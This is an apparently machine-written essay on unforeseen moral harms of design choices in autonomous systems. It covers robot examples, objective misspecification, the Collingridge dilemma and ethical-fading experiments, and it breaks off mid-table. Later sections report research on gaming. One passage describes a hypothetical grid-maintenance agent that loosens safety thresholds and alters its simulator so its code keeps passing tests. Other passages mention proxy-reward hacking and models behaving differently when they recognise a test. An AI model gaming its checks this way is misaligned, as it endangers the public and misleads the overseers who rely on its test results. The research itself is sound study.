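# Hidden Moral Consequences of Design Choices in Autonomous Systems

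## What makes a moral consequence hidden

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car or a software agent. Its designers decide in advance how it will act, and some of its actions harm or wrong people in ways the designers never considered. A hidden moral consequence is a morally significant effect of a design choice that the designers did not notice, or did not recognise as moral, when they made the choice.

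In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Scheutz describes a case he calls hypothetical but not unlikely. A cat jumps onto a robot vacuum cleaner that has stopped on the floor. When the machine quickly starts moving again, the frightened cat jumps off awkwardly and sprains its ankle. This could happen even if every part of the vacuum cleaner were working properly. Scheutz attributes the harm to precautions that suit the contexts designers had in mind but fail in others. In another of his examples, the precaution itself causes the harm. A delivery robot in a warehouse detects a worker close by and its obstacle avoidance brings it to a sudden stop, so the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The harm can also be emotional, as with Scheutz's example of a doll whose realistic crying makes its toddler owner cry too.

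### How autonomy moves the decision

Someone using an ordinary vacuum cleaner sees the cat before switching it on and decides then whether to frighten it, probably without noticing the decision. With the robot vacuum, an engineer in effect made the same decision months earlier, with no cat in view, by choosing how sharply the machine pulls away from rest and whether it first checks for a weight on its lid. Both are design-time choices, which are decisions about an objective, a threshold, a default or a training signal that builders make during development and that later fix how the system acts. The restart with the cat aboard is an autonomous action, because the system selects it and carries it out without anyone approving that particular restart.

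Scheutz writes the simplest form of a robot's decision rule as "in S do A", where S is a situation and A is an action. What counts as S depends on what the robot can detect. A stopped robot vacuum cleaner with no weight sensor cannot detect whether a cat is sitting on it, so both cases count as the same situation and the rule produces the same action.

Scheutz then tries to repair the rule for a case where A is wrong in S. The designer can give the robot a set of impermissible actions and let it perform A only if A is not in the set. But then the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. So the designer adds inaction to the set and has the robot take the best permissible action that remains. If none remains, the robot needs another rule, such as taking the action with the highest utility, the number it uses to rank its options. That number may not reflect how serious a wrong each option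 would be. Scheutz concludes that patches are not enough and that robots need moral reasoning of their own. One can also conclude, more simply, that every patch is another design-time choice, because somebody has to write the list of impermissible actions before the situation arises.

Machines that learn also have this problem. Their designers choose a training signal instead of explicit rules, and Scheutz thinks learning makes the problem worse because it gives designers less control in a world where things they did not anticipate keep happening. A training signal often rewards a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about, such as floor area covered in place of a pleasant home. A side effect is a change the system causes that its objective neither rewards nor penalises, such as the sprained ankle.

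### Unanticipated and unintended consequences

In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton described effects, welcome or unwelcome, that the people acting did not foresee. He wrote that an action's consequences are, strictly, only what would not have happened without it, though in practice they come from the interplay between the action and its circumstances. The vacuum cleaner is an example, because the sprain required both the restart and the cat.

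*Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020), an essay on how people in technology use Merton's idea, groups his obstacles to foresight into three kinds. The first is ignorance. The second is error, such as assuming that an action that worked before will work in a new situation. The third is what Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest", where a person cares so much about the immediate result that they don't consider any others. This third obstacle is hardly a lack of knowledge, since the person could have foreseen the effect by stopping to look.

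Later writers mostly replaced Merton's word with "unintended", which means something different. An unanticipated consequence is one that nobody foresaw, while an unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed at, though somebody may have foreseen it. A dentist, for example, foresees causing pain without aiming to. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an interview study with 20 computer science researchers about the effects of their inventions, includes a diagram in which all unanticipated consequences are unintended, but unintended consequences may be anticipated or unanticipated.

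Parvin and Pollock object that the word "unintended" still suggests ignorance, and so excuses designers from harm they could foresee. Their essay opens with a conversation, a composite of several they have had, between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for "smart cities". He praises a central control room that could clear the traffic for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the risk of a hack or breakdown spreading across the whole city, the mining and disposal of the sensors, and the patients who would reach the hospital sooner only to wait there. He answers that there are always unintended consequences. But she has just listed them, so he now anticipates them even if he had not before. Parvin and Pollock call this posture the "angel trick". The designer claims authority over one small area, like an angel under orders, and professes to be powerless everywhere else. They add that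 when an unplanned effect turns out to be good, its ownership "seems readily claimed".

A composite anecdote is weak evidence because it doesn't show how often designers use this excuse, and Parvin and Pollock acknowledge that we cannot know designers' intentions. They also acknowledge that the milder word, "unintended", is useful because it lets a critic raise a problem without blaming anyone. Do and colleagues quote the objection but keep the word, defining it to include effects that innovators could have foreseen and did not address.

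The hardest part of the objection to answer seems to be that an effect nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. The encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* notes that responsibility may depend on effects people should have anticipated as well as those they knew about. Now that Scheutz has published the example of the cat, a vacuum cleaner manufacturer would have some trouble calling that case unforeseeable.

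### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

If the designers miss an effect, the machine might still catch it, depending on what sort of machine it is. The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification in 2006 that Scheutz and many others have since used. In a version for general readers from 2009, Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, describes the kinds as follows:

- Ethical impact agents are agents whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
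- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations in their design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are aircraft systems that warn pilots when the ground is near and cash machines that check the available funds.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

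The boundaries between these kinds of agent are loose. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that one agent can be of several kinds and that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker sorts are not agents at all. This dispute matters little for hidden consequences, because on either view the cat is hurt as a result of a designer's choice.

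Scheutz counts the vacuum cleaner, doll and warehouse robot in his examples as implicit ethical agents. Their precautions cover the cases their designers considered. Outside those cases, the machines still have an impact, but they cannot detect the harm they cause and so cannot learn from it. Moor imagines a similar case, in which a program compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It works through the 1990s, but from 2000 it treats new dates as earlier than old ones. Moor classes it as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, though its code has not changed.

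The people who design impact agents and implicit agents have to do any moral thinking for them. An explicit agent could in principle do some of its own. In 2009 Moor thought such machines were still science fiction. That is harder to say now that language models can discuss a dilemma at length, but discussing a dilemma is easier than spotting one. The first problem on Scheutz's list of open problems for moral robots is how to detect a morally charged context.

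### Four ways of being hidden

The idea that morality can be hidden in a design is not new. Brey (2000), in *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, complained that his field spent its effort on practices already in dispute, such as hacking and software theft, and neglected "opaque" ones, which have moral import that few people recognise. He gave two reasons for opacity. Sometimes people do not know about a practice, as most internet users did not know how others could monitor them. Sometimes they know the practice well and take it to be neutral, as with search engines. Brey was thinking mainly of the public, however, and whoever built the monitoring knew about it. From the designer's side, a consequence can be hidden in four ways:

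1. Nobody foresaw the effect. A vacuum cleaner starts up under a cat.
2. The designers foresaw the effect but did not see it as moral. Programmers know that their ranking method pushes some websites down the page, and regard this as a question of relevance.
3. The designers saw the effect as moral but took it to be someone else's concern. A traffic engineer leaves surveillance to the policy makers.
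4. The effect appears only when many small actions add up. One car journey does next to nothing to a city's air, while dependence on cars pollutes it, a stock example that Andrews (2021), in *If a Colleague Asks*, also uses.

More foresight would have saved the cat. Engineers look for such cases through hazard analysis, a step-by-step search, done before anyone uses a system, for the ways it could cause harm. Hazard analysis is less useful when the team already knows about an effect but does not think of it as harm. The team then lacks moral awareness, which means recognising that a decision has a moral aspect, before judging what is right. Psychologists use the term "ethical fading" for when people lose sight of that aspect because they have framed the decision as technical, legal or commercial.

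A case from Scheutz illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. A robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. Suppose two versions of the robot have the same moral costs in their calculations but different energy costs. One may carry the person, while the other calls for help because lifting uses too much power. The engineer who set the energy figure could well have known that it would discourage heavy lifting, but thought of this only as a matter of battery life.

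Whether such an effect counts as moral depends partly on where one draws the line, and Brey admits that any line will be controversial. He takes moral values to concern right and wrong, good and bad, praise and blame, which excludes efficiency, profit and the maximum voltage of a device. His working test is that a design has potential moral importance if it distributes power or goods unequally, reduces privacy or freedom in the ordinary sense of those words, or affects some other value that most of society shares. Brey prefers to start from these loose notions and bring in moral theory later, because anyone who rejects a particular theory of privacy can also reject a finding based on it.

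Effects that designers leave to someone else don't fit neatly into the definition of a hidden consequence, since the designers noticed them and saw them as moral. They belong here because the design still leaves them out. The smart-city enthusiast expects policy makers to deal with surveillance, but says they have yet to give him clear direction. He is sympathetic about hospital waiting times, but addressing them falls under a different budget. He knows about both problems, but no requirement, test or threshold in the traffic system will reflect either. An impact assessment, a documented review of who may be affected and how, normally done before deployment, can bring these effects back into consideration. It probably helps only if someone is then accountable for each of them.

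Accumulation hides harm in a different way, because a reviewer who inspects a single action may be correct to find nothing wrong with it. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) describes a programmer who had a bank's computer pay into his own account the fractions of a cent left over from rounding customers' interest. The theft was deliberate, but like accidental harms of this kind, it escaped attention because each amount was too small to notice. Helliwell (2015), in *Mundane Consequences of the Unintended*, notes that minor effects of technologies and services add, perhaps imperceptibly, to a person's daily frustration. *Unintended Consequences* notes that decision makers may ignore an effect they anticipated because it seems minor, and that cumulative or interactive effects can then make it more serious.

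Finding harms like these requires counting them, which is possible after release from records of the system in use. Developers of language models can also use deployment simulation, in which they replay contexts from real past use with an unreleased model to see how it would behave. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates this method because it may change the model's behaviour.

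The four ways overlap, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart. If a vet's records show a cat with a sprained ankle, the design team may never have thought of cats, may have thought of them but seen only a question of motor control, or may have left pets to whoever wrote the instruction manual.

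## Theoretical arguments that designers cannot foresee every harm

A manufacturer that has heard about the cat can fit a weight sensor to its vacuum cleaner, but writers since 1960 have argued that the list of such fixes will never be complete. Some think that machines act too fast for people to follow, or that the world keeps producing situations nobody has described. Others argue from the mathematics of objectives, or from harms so rare that no single action reveals them. These arguments don't depend on accident records, so they apply even to systems that nobody has built yet, but this also makes it easy to overstate what they prove.

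### Wiener on machines that learn

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it, which many people in the 1950s thought impossible. His main evidence was a type of checkers program that scored each possible move on features such as the pieces it would win or lose and how freely the remaining pieces could move. Between games, the program used its record to work out which weighting of those features best matched the games it had won. The programmer had chosen the features but not the final weights, and after 10 to 20 hours of play the program could beat the programmer.

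Wiener then added that people control a machine by feedback. They see what it is doing and correct it, so the information has to reach them while a correction can still help. He compared a failure of this feedback to locomotor ataxia, in which patients' muscles may work well but they fall because they cannot sense where their limbs are. In the same way, the owner of a fast machine may have an off switch and not know when to press it. Wiener allowed that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished the job. If we cannot step in, he concluded, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

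He gave two examples of a purpose that falls short of this. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war has to learn from war games because it cannot practise on real wars. If the scoring rules of the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. His other example is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

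The bottle factory was slow by a computer's standards. The owner had six months to notice the problem, and a walk through the warehouse would probably have revealed it. The bottles piled up faster than news of them reached anyone who could act on it. Wiener's argument is more widely useful because it also covers slow machines with slow reporting, but this weakens its conclusion. Control fails when nobody watches the right thing in time, even if somebody could have.

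### The open world

Scheutz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on speed. His premise is that the world is "open", meaning that things and events keep appearing that robot designers could not have anticipated. He considers it self-evident that robots in such a world will sometimes make bad decisions. He then makes the stronger claim that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, so that every option, including doing nothing, may harm someone.

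One of his examples is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. Its designers have sensibly required it to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The person is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, which in this case would have no harmful side effects. The request would normally be routine, but the wireless connection is down, and the robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor without success. It must either leave the person in needless pain or break a rule that exists to protect patients.

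Harm can also build up without any single bad decision. Scheutz describes a factory robot that misunderstands a spoken command. The instructor gets angry, which distorts their voice and makes the speech recogniser do even worse on the next command. He also describes a robot that helps a disabled person with chores. The person grows fond of it over time, although its designers meant it only as a physical aid and it cannot return the affection its behaviour suggests.

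These cases show that moral problems can arise in unlikely places, but not how often they do. The claim that "any decision can become morally charged" is true even if most decisions never become so. The examples are also awkward evidence for unforeseeable harms, because Scheutz thought of all of them in advance, and a lost network connection is one of the first things a hazard analysis would consider. The best evidence would be a harm that designers cannot anticipate, but nobody could give an example of one.

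Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, separate implementation faults, such as software bugs, from design faults, where the designers did not consider some possible scenario. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can prevent bugs as long as the specification is right. They call design faults "inescapable" because the real environment is always richer than any model of it. A design can still work if the environment is stable enough to produce only a few minor exceptions to the model, but they add that this often stops being true once the environment consists of people. The argument that designers cannot foresee every harm is therefore much stronger for a robot in somebody's home than for one that welds car doors behind a fence.

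Scheutz proposes giving the robot itself moral reasoning, but this would still require some foresight, because someone would have to decide what the robot can perceive. The robot in the pain example at least has the information that the person is in pain.

### The design-time knowledge gap

Designers also have incomplete knowledge of the machine itself. Philosophers of engineering call this uncertainty about both the machine and its surroundings the design-time knowledge gap. The engineers of a self-driving car, like those of the robot vacuum cleaner, make the moral decisions in advance, when they cannot know exactly what the car will encounter or how it will respond.

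The standard thought experiment involves two self-driving cars with the same hardware and software, one painted bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has more accidents in places with many pedestrians because they find it harder to see. The designers had treated the cars as identical because paint colour was outside the scope of the design. Colour may matter just as much for cars with human drivers, but when a grey car hits someone, courts consider the driver's responsibility and not the paint. A self-driving car has no driver, so responsibility for the effects of its colour shifts to the designers.

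The inside of an autonomous car is also hard to know because the car consists of layers, with driving software on top of an operating system, on top of a computer, on top of a vehicle. Each layer relies on the ones beneath it and cannot fully check them. Researchers have built a simple layered system from DNA that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly as long as the chemistry works. In the wrong chemical conditions, the system may still produce a move, and nothing at the level of the strategy would reveal that the move is wrong.

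Heat has a less dramatic effect in a real car. Computers slow themselves down when they get hot, so on a hot day the car may have time for fewer calculations and may recognise objects less reliably. An engineer may prove that the program always keeps a safe distance, but the proof assumes that the layers beneath the program, including the hardware, work properly. The guarantee may therefore fail if the program drives the car into heat that slows the hardware.

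The argument is convincing about harms that come from unusual combinations of properties, but much less convincing about the harm in its own best-known example, the two cars. Visibility is a familiar topic in road safety, which is why road workers wear bright jackets. Any team that thought of colour could test it, though they would have to think of it among everything else. Suppose a car has 20 properties that might matter in this way, and each can take two values. Comparing every combination would mean testing 2²⁰ cars, a little over a million. Changing one property at a time would take only 20 comparisons with the original car and would probably reveal the effect of grey paint, but it would miss a harm that occurs only when a car has both grey paint and a quiet motor.

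### The omitted variable

Even designers who know the machine and its surroundings perfectly have to specify what it should aim for, and they may leave something out. In an invented example, a delivery robot chooses the route with the highest score R, which rewards speed and low energy use. Its designers would, on reflection, want it to maximize U = R − h, where h is the harm to people along the way.

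| Route | Score R | Harm h | True value U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the school gate | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Through the market | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Along the ring road | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The robot compares only the scores and takes the school route, which is worth 5, although the market route is worth 8. Even the ring road, which the robot ranks last, would have been better.

If the harm were 3 on every route, the robot would make the same choice as its designers even with h left out. It chooses wrongly here because the harms differ by more than the scores do. The school route scores one point higher on R than the market route but does four more points of harm. If the robot gets better at searching, it might find a fourth route across the school playground, with a score of 11 and a harm of 20. It would take that route because the score is higher, even though the greater harm brings the true value down to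 −9.

Some experimental evidence supports this last step. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work on AI and the law of agency, quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often gained higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones. More capable agents don't always do worse on true reward, because a better search can also find a route that is both faster and safer.

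In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) expressed the pattern as a theorem. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The designer can include only J of the attributes in the robot's objective, where J < L. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase that objective as much as possible.

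Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. Suppose that the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, all four scores reach 5 and utility rises to its maximum of 20. The objective has risen from 2 to 10 but can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two scores are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

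A designer who watched the system only up to the midpoint would have seen the objective and the true utility rise together, and might reasonably have concluded that the objective was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually drives utility down to any chosen level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the designer picked and whatever method the robot uses. The first condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that compactness is necessary for the guarantee.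 The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough. The loss in the example stopped at 14.1 because diversity and well-being could not go below zero, so this condition was not met.

The same model has two possible solutions. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, gains in a suitably chosen objective are real gains. But the robot must then protect many things that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard. Alternatively, a person can revise the objective at regular intervals. This fails if the robot is allowed to ruin one attribute for a tiny gain in another, since the only safe course is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, however, the person can guarantee some improvement by always listing the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the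 utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the amount of limited resources the increase uses. In the example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity with about 0.07, so the person should list revenue. Once all four scores reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop or change the objective.

The person in this model sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what they value, but can't put all of it into the objective. The theorem therefore applies equally to harms that designers know about but leave out and to harms they have never thought of. A health-care program that uses the cost of treatment as a proxy for the need for treatment could be an example of either. The difference matters for the remedy, because a person who has not noticed that diversity is falling has no reason to revise the objective.

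An objective that includes everything relevant can still go wrong if it gives something slightly the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a very valuable goal through an intermediate state, which is useful only because it leads to the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy objective gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets more proxy reward on average by staying there permanently than by going on to the goal.

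### Harms that appear only in the total

Most public discussion of self-driving cars has concerned emergencies. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road, and the software calculates that the car cannot brake in time. The reader has to say what the car should do, which is obviously a moral question. The case is a version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

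Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, start from the agreed premise that autonomous cars ought to save lives. They cite the German ethics code for automated vehicles, which accepts such vehicles only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. But a fleet could meet that standard and still change who suffers the remaining harm. An ordinary choice of equipment can do this. For example, a bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some vehicles, protects the vehicle but can make a pedestrian's injuries worse. Later researchers also credit Bonnefon and colleagues with the idea of a "statistical trolley". If the same traffic situation happens a million times, some accidents are unavoidable, and small adjustments to the car's behaviour affect who is in them.

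Lane position is the clearest case. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a car that can stay in the middle of its lane, where a collision of any kind is least likely, or drive closer to a single cyclist to reduce the risk of hitting a car with four people in it. The numbers below are invented and use a version in which the car moves away from the cyclist instead. They show injuries per billion times a car passes a cyclist.

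| Position in lane | Injuries to cyclists | Injuries to car occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Shifted slightly | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The engineer who sets the car's position in its lane may be thinking only about comfort, since passengers tend to like a car that holds a steady line in the middle. But the setting also trades cyclists' safety against occupants' safety. Shifting the car reduces injuries to cyclists from 6 to 3 and raises injuries to occupants from 2 to 4, which prevents one injury overall. If an occupant's injury counts w times as much as a cyclist's, the weighted total is 6 + 2w in the centre and 3 + 4w in the shifted position. Staying in the centre is therefore better only for someone who thinks an occupant's injury matters more than 1.5 times as much as a cyclist's.

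A manufacturer might defend such a weighting by saying that it owes special care to the people who bought its cars. A cyclist could answer that the occupants are the ones who benefit from the journey, so they should accept more of the risk. The engineer who chose the centre for comfort has taken the manufacturer's side, probably without knowing that the choice was open to dispute.

Nobody could notice this from a single pass, because the chance of an injury is less than one in a hundred million. But a million cars that each pass 20 cyclists a day make a billion passes in 50 days. Over a year, the centred fleet would injure about 44 cyclists and 15 occupants, and the shifted fleet would injure about 22 cyclists and 29 occupants.

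Aggregation is the weakest of these arguments for proving that designers could not have known. Anyone who considers the question can see that moving away from cyclists will probably protect them and expose somebody else. But a test programme of a million passes would be too small to measure the size of either effect. It would produce an average of 0.008 injuries, so more than 99 times out of 100 it would record none, whichever position the car took.

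### Collingridge's dilemma

The general form of this difficulty is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

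Software seems to weaken the second premise of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are known. A manufacturer can alter the lane position of its whole fleet overnight, which it could never do with bull bars or grey paint. But before it does, regulators may have approved the original setting and cyclists may have learned to expect it. Somebody also has to decide that the change is worth making, which usually requires evidence that someone has already been harmed.

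Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, explains why that evidence tends to come late. In the United States, a person who sues over a harmful product typically has to show that the harm has happened, and legislators often act only after an issue has attracted headlines and organised campaigners. Andrews finds this approach morally unsatisfying but sees practical advantages in it, because it can rest on evidence and is less likely to waste money on trivial worries. He suggests building in chances to learn early. He reads several historical cases as showing that societies often miss the chance to prevent harm before a technology is introduced, and then try to prevent it before the technology becomes widespread.

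Early learning works well for frequent harms. If robot vacuum cleaners often frightened cats, a trial in a few hundred homes would probably reveal it within weeks. Injuries from the lane position are much harder to detect this way because they are rare. A trial fleet of 10,000 cars, each passing 20 cyclists a day, would need almost 14 years to make a billion passes, and distinguishing seven injuries from eight would take far longer. Engineers could instead count near misses, which are much more common, but only if they recorded the distance to cyclists, and an engineer who thinks of lane position as a comfort setting may not do so.

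### Some harm and this harm

All of these arguments face the same objection. They give good reasons to think that any list of harms designers draw up will be incomplete, but they do not show that any particular harm is impossible to foresee. Someone who proofreads a 900-page book can be almost certain that a misprint remains, even if they could have caught each misprint in it. So a company whose robot has injured someone cannot defend itself by pointing out that designers cannot foresee every harm. That defense would excuse every injury, including those that a few hours' thought would have prevented.

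A harm can be missing from a system's objective and still be easy to foresee, as an example from Sileno and colleagues shows. Someone asks an automatic planner to catch as many fish as possible with as little effort as possible, and it recommends fishing with bombs. The objective left out the damage to the ecosystem, just as the delivery robot's score left out the people at the school gate. But anybody who reads the plan can see the problem and add a constraint before the plan is carried out. This kind of review requires a plan that people can read and enough time to read it, and Wiener's machines provided neither.

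Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers cannot hope to list every harm. They consider a very capable agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out this failure, or any other, after identifying it, but they think there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

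A theorem by Marklund and colleagues gives the minimum number of bits of information that an agent's objective must carry about what its designers really value for the agent to stay above a given safety threshold. This minimum is D/p, where p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. When p is small, any single safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designers need a list of roughly 1/p alternatives. D compares the safety threshold with the value that an agent produces when it pursues an arbitrary goal, and it grows as that value approaches zero. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the grid might take terabytes and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

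The minimum depends heavily on these guesses. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary goal and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photographs. This is only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be vastly greater, but the theorem alone does not prove that it is.

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning about one harm teaches nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement could stay just as large in that case, but leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. This is the most important gap for human foresight, because people foresee kinds of harm, and a designer who has read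 about the cat will also worry about a puppy and perhaps a toddler.

Whether the designers could have foreseen a particular harm therefore depends on the harm, what they knew, and what it would have taken to check. Andrews borrows the term "predictable surprises" for events that catch people out because they failed to recognise the important factors, follow the trends or commit resources in time. He adds that this failure may come from a lack of competence or from bad incentives as easily as from a moral lapse. No general argument can separate these explanations. An investigator would want to know whether anyone had measured how well pedestrians could see the grey car, and whether anyone had tested the robot that could not reach its supervisor with the router unplugged.

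## Experiments and interviews on why people overlook moral issues

An engineer who centres a car in its lane for the passengers' comfort probably knows that cyclists use the same road, but doesn't think of this as a reason to choose another setting. Psychologists have studied lapses of this kind for decades, mostly with games unrelated to engineering, and a few researchers have interviewed people who design software and robots. Their results leave two explanations open. People may fail to notice the moral issue, or they may have reasons, such as money or a deadline, to avoid thinking about it.

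### Moral awareness and ethical fading

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four steps: noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, judging what would be right, deciding to put that ahead of other aims, and carrying it out. Anyone who misses the first step, moral awareness, never gets as far as judging what would be right. For example, an engineer may have strong views about the safety of cyclists but never apply them to a setting that the team classifies as a matter of comfort.

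Ethical fading is one way people overlook a moral issue. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, point out that the issue may be obvious to an outsider, and may even have been obvious to the same person a week earlier. They divide a negotiator's decision into three phases. Before the negotiation, people predict that they will follow their values. During it, they ask what makes sense for them at that moment. Afterwards, they remember their behaviour as closer to their values than it was. If designers are similar, asking them about ethics before or after a project will make their conduct during it seem more ethical than it is.

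Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, treat fading as a form of self-deception and name four things that make it easier: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small decisions, mistakes about causes, and the limits of one's own perspective. They wrote about organisations in general, but all four could easily occur in a design team. Engineers might use "edge case" for a pedestrian the car fails to detect. They might trim a safety margin slightly in each of ten releases, although nobody would have accepted the whole cut at once. They might blame a collision on the cyclist's swerve and ignore how close the car was. They might also feel the pressure of their own deadline every day but never meet the cyclists their car could hit.

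### Experiments with small fines

The experiments behind this idea predate the 2004 paper. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, reported three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) describe the set-up in a newspaper article, *Stumbling into bad behavior*. Participants played a manufacturer in an industry known for emitting toxic gas. Environmentalists were pressuring the industry, and the manufacturers had agreed to run costly equipment to limit emissions and ward off legislation. The experimenters told some participants that they would face a modest fine for breaking the agreement, and told others that they would face no penalty.

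Tenbrunsel and Messick found in both of their first two studies that weak sanctions led to less cooperation than no sanctions. Participants who faced a fine cheated more, although an economist would expect a fine to reduce cheating by making it more expensive. In the second study, sanctions also led participants to see a business decision where they might otherwise have seen an ethical one.

Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this with two effects. In the signalling effect, a sanction influences which kind of decision people think they face. In the processing effect, the kind of decision they think they face determines what they consider, including whether they pay attention to the size of the penalty. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 a year to run, the fine is $30,000, and inspectors catch half of the cheats. A manager who sees an ethical decision asks whether it is right to break the agreement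 and ignores the fine. A manager who sees a business decision works out that cheating costs $15,000 on average and saves $100,000. With a fine of $300,000, cheating would cost $150,000 on average, so the same manager would keep the agreement. The small fine is the worst option because it removes the moral reason to cooperate without providing a strong enough financial one. Tenbrunsel and Messick's third study supported the processing effect.

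Later work supports the effect on behaviour better than it supports the explanation. In *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) used a gift exchange game, in which one player pays another, who then decides how much to give in return. They confirmed that the power to punish can reduce cooperation, but found that this effect disappeared when the punishment was stronger, which fits the idea that weak penalties do the harm. However, they varied only the strength and timing of the punishment, and did not test whether it stopped players from seeing their decision as a moral one. Outside the laboratory, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) reported that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres started fining them for lateness.

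All of these results could also have another explanation, which is that people may take a small fine as a sign that whoever set it considers the offence minor. They would then have thought about how wrong the offence is and judged it leniently, rather than failed to think about it. Formal sanctions can also strengthen a moral norm, since people in some studies felt guiltier about not cooperating when a sanction existed. A company that charges a team's budget a small sum for each unresolved safety complaint might get fewer complaints resolved, but these experiments are not strong enough evidence to be confident that it would.

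### Telling a machine what to do

Designers of autonomous systems act mainly by giving instructions to machines, and the form of those instructions seems to greatly affect people's honesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported 13 experiments, beginning with a standard test of cheating. Participants watched a die roll on a screen, reported the number, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

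In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 adults in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report them. In the second, with 801 adults, the three machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated, the results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

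| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes too high, or always 6 | About 50% |
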